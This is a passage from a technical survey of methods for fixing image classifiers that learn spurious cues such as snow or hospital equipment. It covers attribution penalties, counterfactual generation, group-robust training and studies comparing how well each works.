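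Suppose that the generator removes the snow from a picture of a wolf, and the classifier's label changes from "wolf" to "husky". The teacher sees that the animal is still a wolf, so the edited picture goes into the training data with the label "wolf". After many such decisions, the developer retrains the classifier and repeats the process. The teacher has to know wolves but does not need to have thought of snow. This avoids the step that gave unwarned participants trouble in the dog-breed studies.

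How well the method works depends heavily on the generator. The unrepaired classifier scored 55.3% on slides of tissue that may contain cancer, where the hospital's equipment was the spurious cue. The full method raised the score to 78.7%, but with three older generators it stayed the same or fell.

In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the spurious correlation. A person took that role in only one test, on an artificial dataset of drawn squares where the brightness of the background was the spurious cue. The person's decisions improved the classifier, though less than the network's did. Random decisions reduced it to guessing, so the improvement came from the teacher's knowledge and not simply from extra pictures.

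### Penalising attribution on marked regions

Another approach changes what training minimises. In Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, someone marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training penalises the classifier for responding to them:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the classifier's probability for that class. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if feature d of example n is marked irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the gradient, one of the simplest attributions, so this term grows as the heatmap gets stronger in marked regions. The third term keeps the classifier's parameters θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

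Suppose someone marks the ground in the example with shape and ground. For two classes, the derivative with respect to the ground is w₂(1 − 2p), where p is the probability of "wolf". For a wolf on snow, the classifier with weights 1 and 3 has a derivative of 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.982) = −2.89, whose square is 8.4. The classifier with weights 4 and 0 has a derivative of zero. Both have the same first term, 0.018, so the choice between them depends on the penalty.

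A developer cannot choose λ₁ by validation accuracy, because the validation data contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one made the classifier ignore the labels and guess.

Their main test used handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, whose shade depended on the digit in training and was random in the test. The network scored 55% on this test, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without patches. The penalty restored accuracy to that level. The feedback was again simulated, because the experimenters knew where every patch was. A smaller test with coloured pixels suggests that not every example may need to be marked. Marking 50 examples, 0.2% of the data, was enough to change the rule the network learned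 if every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also tried a version that needs no marks. It trains a classifier, penalises whatever that classifier relied on most, trains another, and repeats. An expert then picks the classifier whose explanations make the most sense. On the digits, the second classifier recovered the lost accuracy. Later ones sometimes went back to using the patch, so the expert's choice matters. Choosing well requires recognising a spurious cue, which people often failed to do in the heatmap experiments.

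### When the heatmap improves more than the classifier

The penalty acts on the explanation, and a clean explanation does not prove that the classifier has stopped relying on the background. A gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change in the input. In the two-feature example, a network could learn a response to the ground that is flat near +1 and −1 and jumps in between. Its gradient with respect to the ground would then be zero for every training photograph, so the heatmap would show nothing on the snow even though the label still depended on it. CAIPI's copies would reveal this dependence because they replace the snow. Ross and colleagues' digit experiment rules out this problem for the network they trained, but only because they also tested it on shifted data.

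Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object to attribution penalties because heatmaps are an unreliable guide to what a network uses, and because the two parts of the loss can pull the parameters in opposite directions, so that training stalls. They propose alternating between two steps instead. The first trains the network on the labels as usual. The second shows it only the informative part of the picture, such as a bird's beak, and adjusts an extra layer so that the whole picture produces similar internal features.

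They trained classifiers on 10 to 1,000 simple drawings and tested whether the rule carried over to new shapes. Across 14 combinations of task, size and class balance, the penalty did better than ordinary training in only 5, while the alternating method did better than both in 13. The alternating method also did best on clean test pictures when the training pictures contained planted coloured or plain squares.

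These results are weaker evidence against the penalty than they seem. The masks in the new study marked the parts of the picture that should matter rather than a known spurious cue, so the penalty presumably had to suppress everything else. Ross and colleagues had a much easier task because they only needed to suppress one small patch. The new study's masks also came from the researchers, so the study provides no evidence about feedback from users.

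### Whether people give good corrections

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether corrections from real people are worse than simulated ones. The 713 participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found a face, and they had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Their corrections were generally satisfactory, and it made little difference whether the wrong boxes came mostly early or mostly late.

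However, the instructions had told participants that the box should enclose the face, so they only had to locate something familiar. They did not have to decide whether it was a legitimate reason for the label, which was the harder part for the workers who judged the abusive messages. The classifier was also fictitious, so the corrections did not repair anything.

Correcting a classifier may also lower people's trust in it, even as the classifier improves. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues in which people who could correct a model trusted it less and thought it less accurate.

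### What removing a cue can cost

Tao and Shokri remark that a developer who knows the cue would do better to remove it from the data than to penalise it. But Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious cue can make a classifier worse, even when the legitimate features fully determine the answer.

In their simplest example, a model predicts a number from two legitimate features, z₁ and z₂. The true answer is 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious cue is s = z₁ + αz₂. There is one training example, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the answer is 2 and the cue is 1. Training picks the weights that fit this example with the smallest sum of squares. Without the cue, the weights are 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂. With the cue, they are 1 for z₁ and 1 for s.

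Since s contains αz₂, the second model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α, although z₂ never varies in its training data. If α is 2, this weight is exactly right, and removing the cue does harm. If α is −2, the weight is further from the true weight than zero is, and removing the cue helps. The correlation between cue and label in the training data is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether removing the cue will help.

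Khani and Liang found a similar mixture in real data. They trained a small network on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict whether the person wore lipstick, with earrings as the spurious cue.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
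| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

An average loss of one point included a gain of 26 points for one group and a loss of 11 for another. In toxic comment classification, removing words for social groups changed accuracy most for comments that contained the word "gay". Accuracy rose by 19 points for the harmless ones and fell by 40 for the toxic ones. Part of that fall may not be a real loss, because the annotators had labelled some comments toxic just for calling a user gay.

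Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. After Khani and Liang removed hair colour from the lipstick classifier, misleading earrings could lower its accuracy by 16.8 points, up from 15.4. The increase is small, but the gender gap also grew after the FIND workers disabled filters.

More data reduces these losses in accuracy. In a test with pairs of digits, the difference between the models with and without the cue shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can help too. Khani and Liang used the model with the cue to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the cue on those labels. Its overall accuracy was 83.2%, so it recovered most of the lost percentage point without using the earrings.

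### Repairs that need no explanation

Developers can also repair a classifier without looking at any explanation, provided they know which training examples contain the cue. They divide the data into groups, such as wolves on snow, wolves off snow, huskies on snow and huskies off snow. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, then trains the classifier on whichever group it handles worst:

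minimise over θ: max over groups g of the average loss in g

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) requires less training because it keeps the trained network and retrains only the last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. FIND's final step is similar, but it uses the original unbalanced data and relies on the mask to keep the cue out.

Bender and colleagues compared both with three repairs based on explanations: their own method, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The last two first locate the direction in the network's internal state that corresponds to the cue, much as TCAV does for a concept. P-ClArC then removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the classifier's sensitivity to it. Such a penalty could also apply to a cue like blur, which has no region to mark. The scores are average accuracy over the four groups, so a classifier that follows only the cue gets about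 50%.

| Dataset | No repair | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiles | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tissue | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The cues were background brightness for the squares, a planted copyright tag for the smiles, sex for blond hair, the hospital for the tissue, and size for the follicles (structures in rat ovaries). The generated counterexamples beat the better of Group DRO and DFR by 33 and 23 points on the two datasets with artificial cues. On the other three datasets, their lead was only 2 to 6 points, and P-ClArC did not beat the better of those two methods on any of them.

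The comparison favored Bender and colleagues' method, because its teacher had learned from data without the spurious correlation. They say their method was at a disadvantage because the others received perfect group labels. But such a teacher is more useful than group labels, since a developer who had one could deploy it instead of the faulty classifier. A fair comparison would need human teachers on the tissue and follicle images.

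The margin also shrinks when the classifier is built on a large pretrained network. When the researchers trained only a final layer on top of UNI, a network pretrained on tissue images, the unrepaired classifier scored 70.6% on the tissue slides, DFR scored 73.6% and the generated counterexamples scored 75.2%. For many developers who start from such a network, spending an hour on group labels might help nearly as much as using a generator and a teacher.

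Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared the same methods with scarce data and very strong cues. They again found that repairs based on explanations generally did better, and that the generated counterexamples improved classifiers most consistently. Both also worked on that method, so their findings are not independent confirmation. They note that ordinary training sometimes did just as well in earlier benchmarks of other repair methods.

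Their study is more informative about where group labels could come from. They tested the methods that need them once with the true labels and once with labels obtained by clustering heatmaps, the technique that had revealed the blue padding around aeroplanes. The clustering had difficulty with complex features and very small groups. An explanation that names the cue may work better. For example, the words DEXTER produced for Waterbirds were good enough to sort the training images.

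Delzer and Bender also found that developers could not reliably choose a method's settings, because the validation data contained too few examples that broke the pattern. For example, only 117 of the 1,507 follicle images show a growing follicle that is small. A validation set with a tenth of the data would contain about 12 of them, so a single image would change the accuracy for that group by about 8 percentage points.
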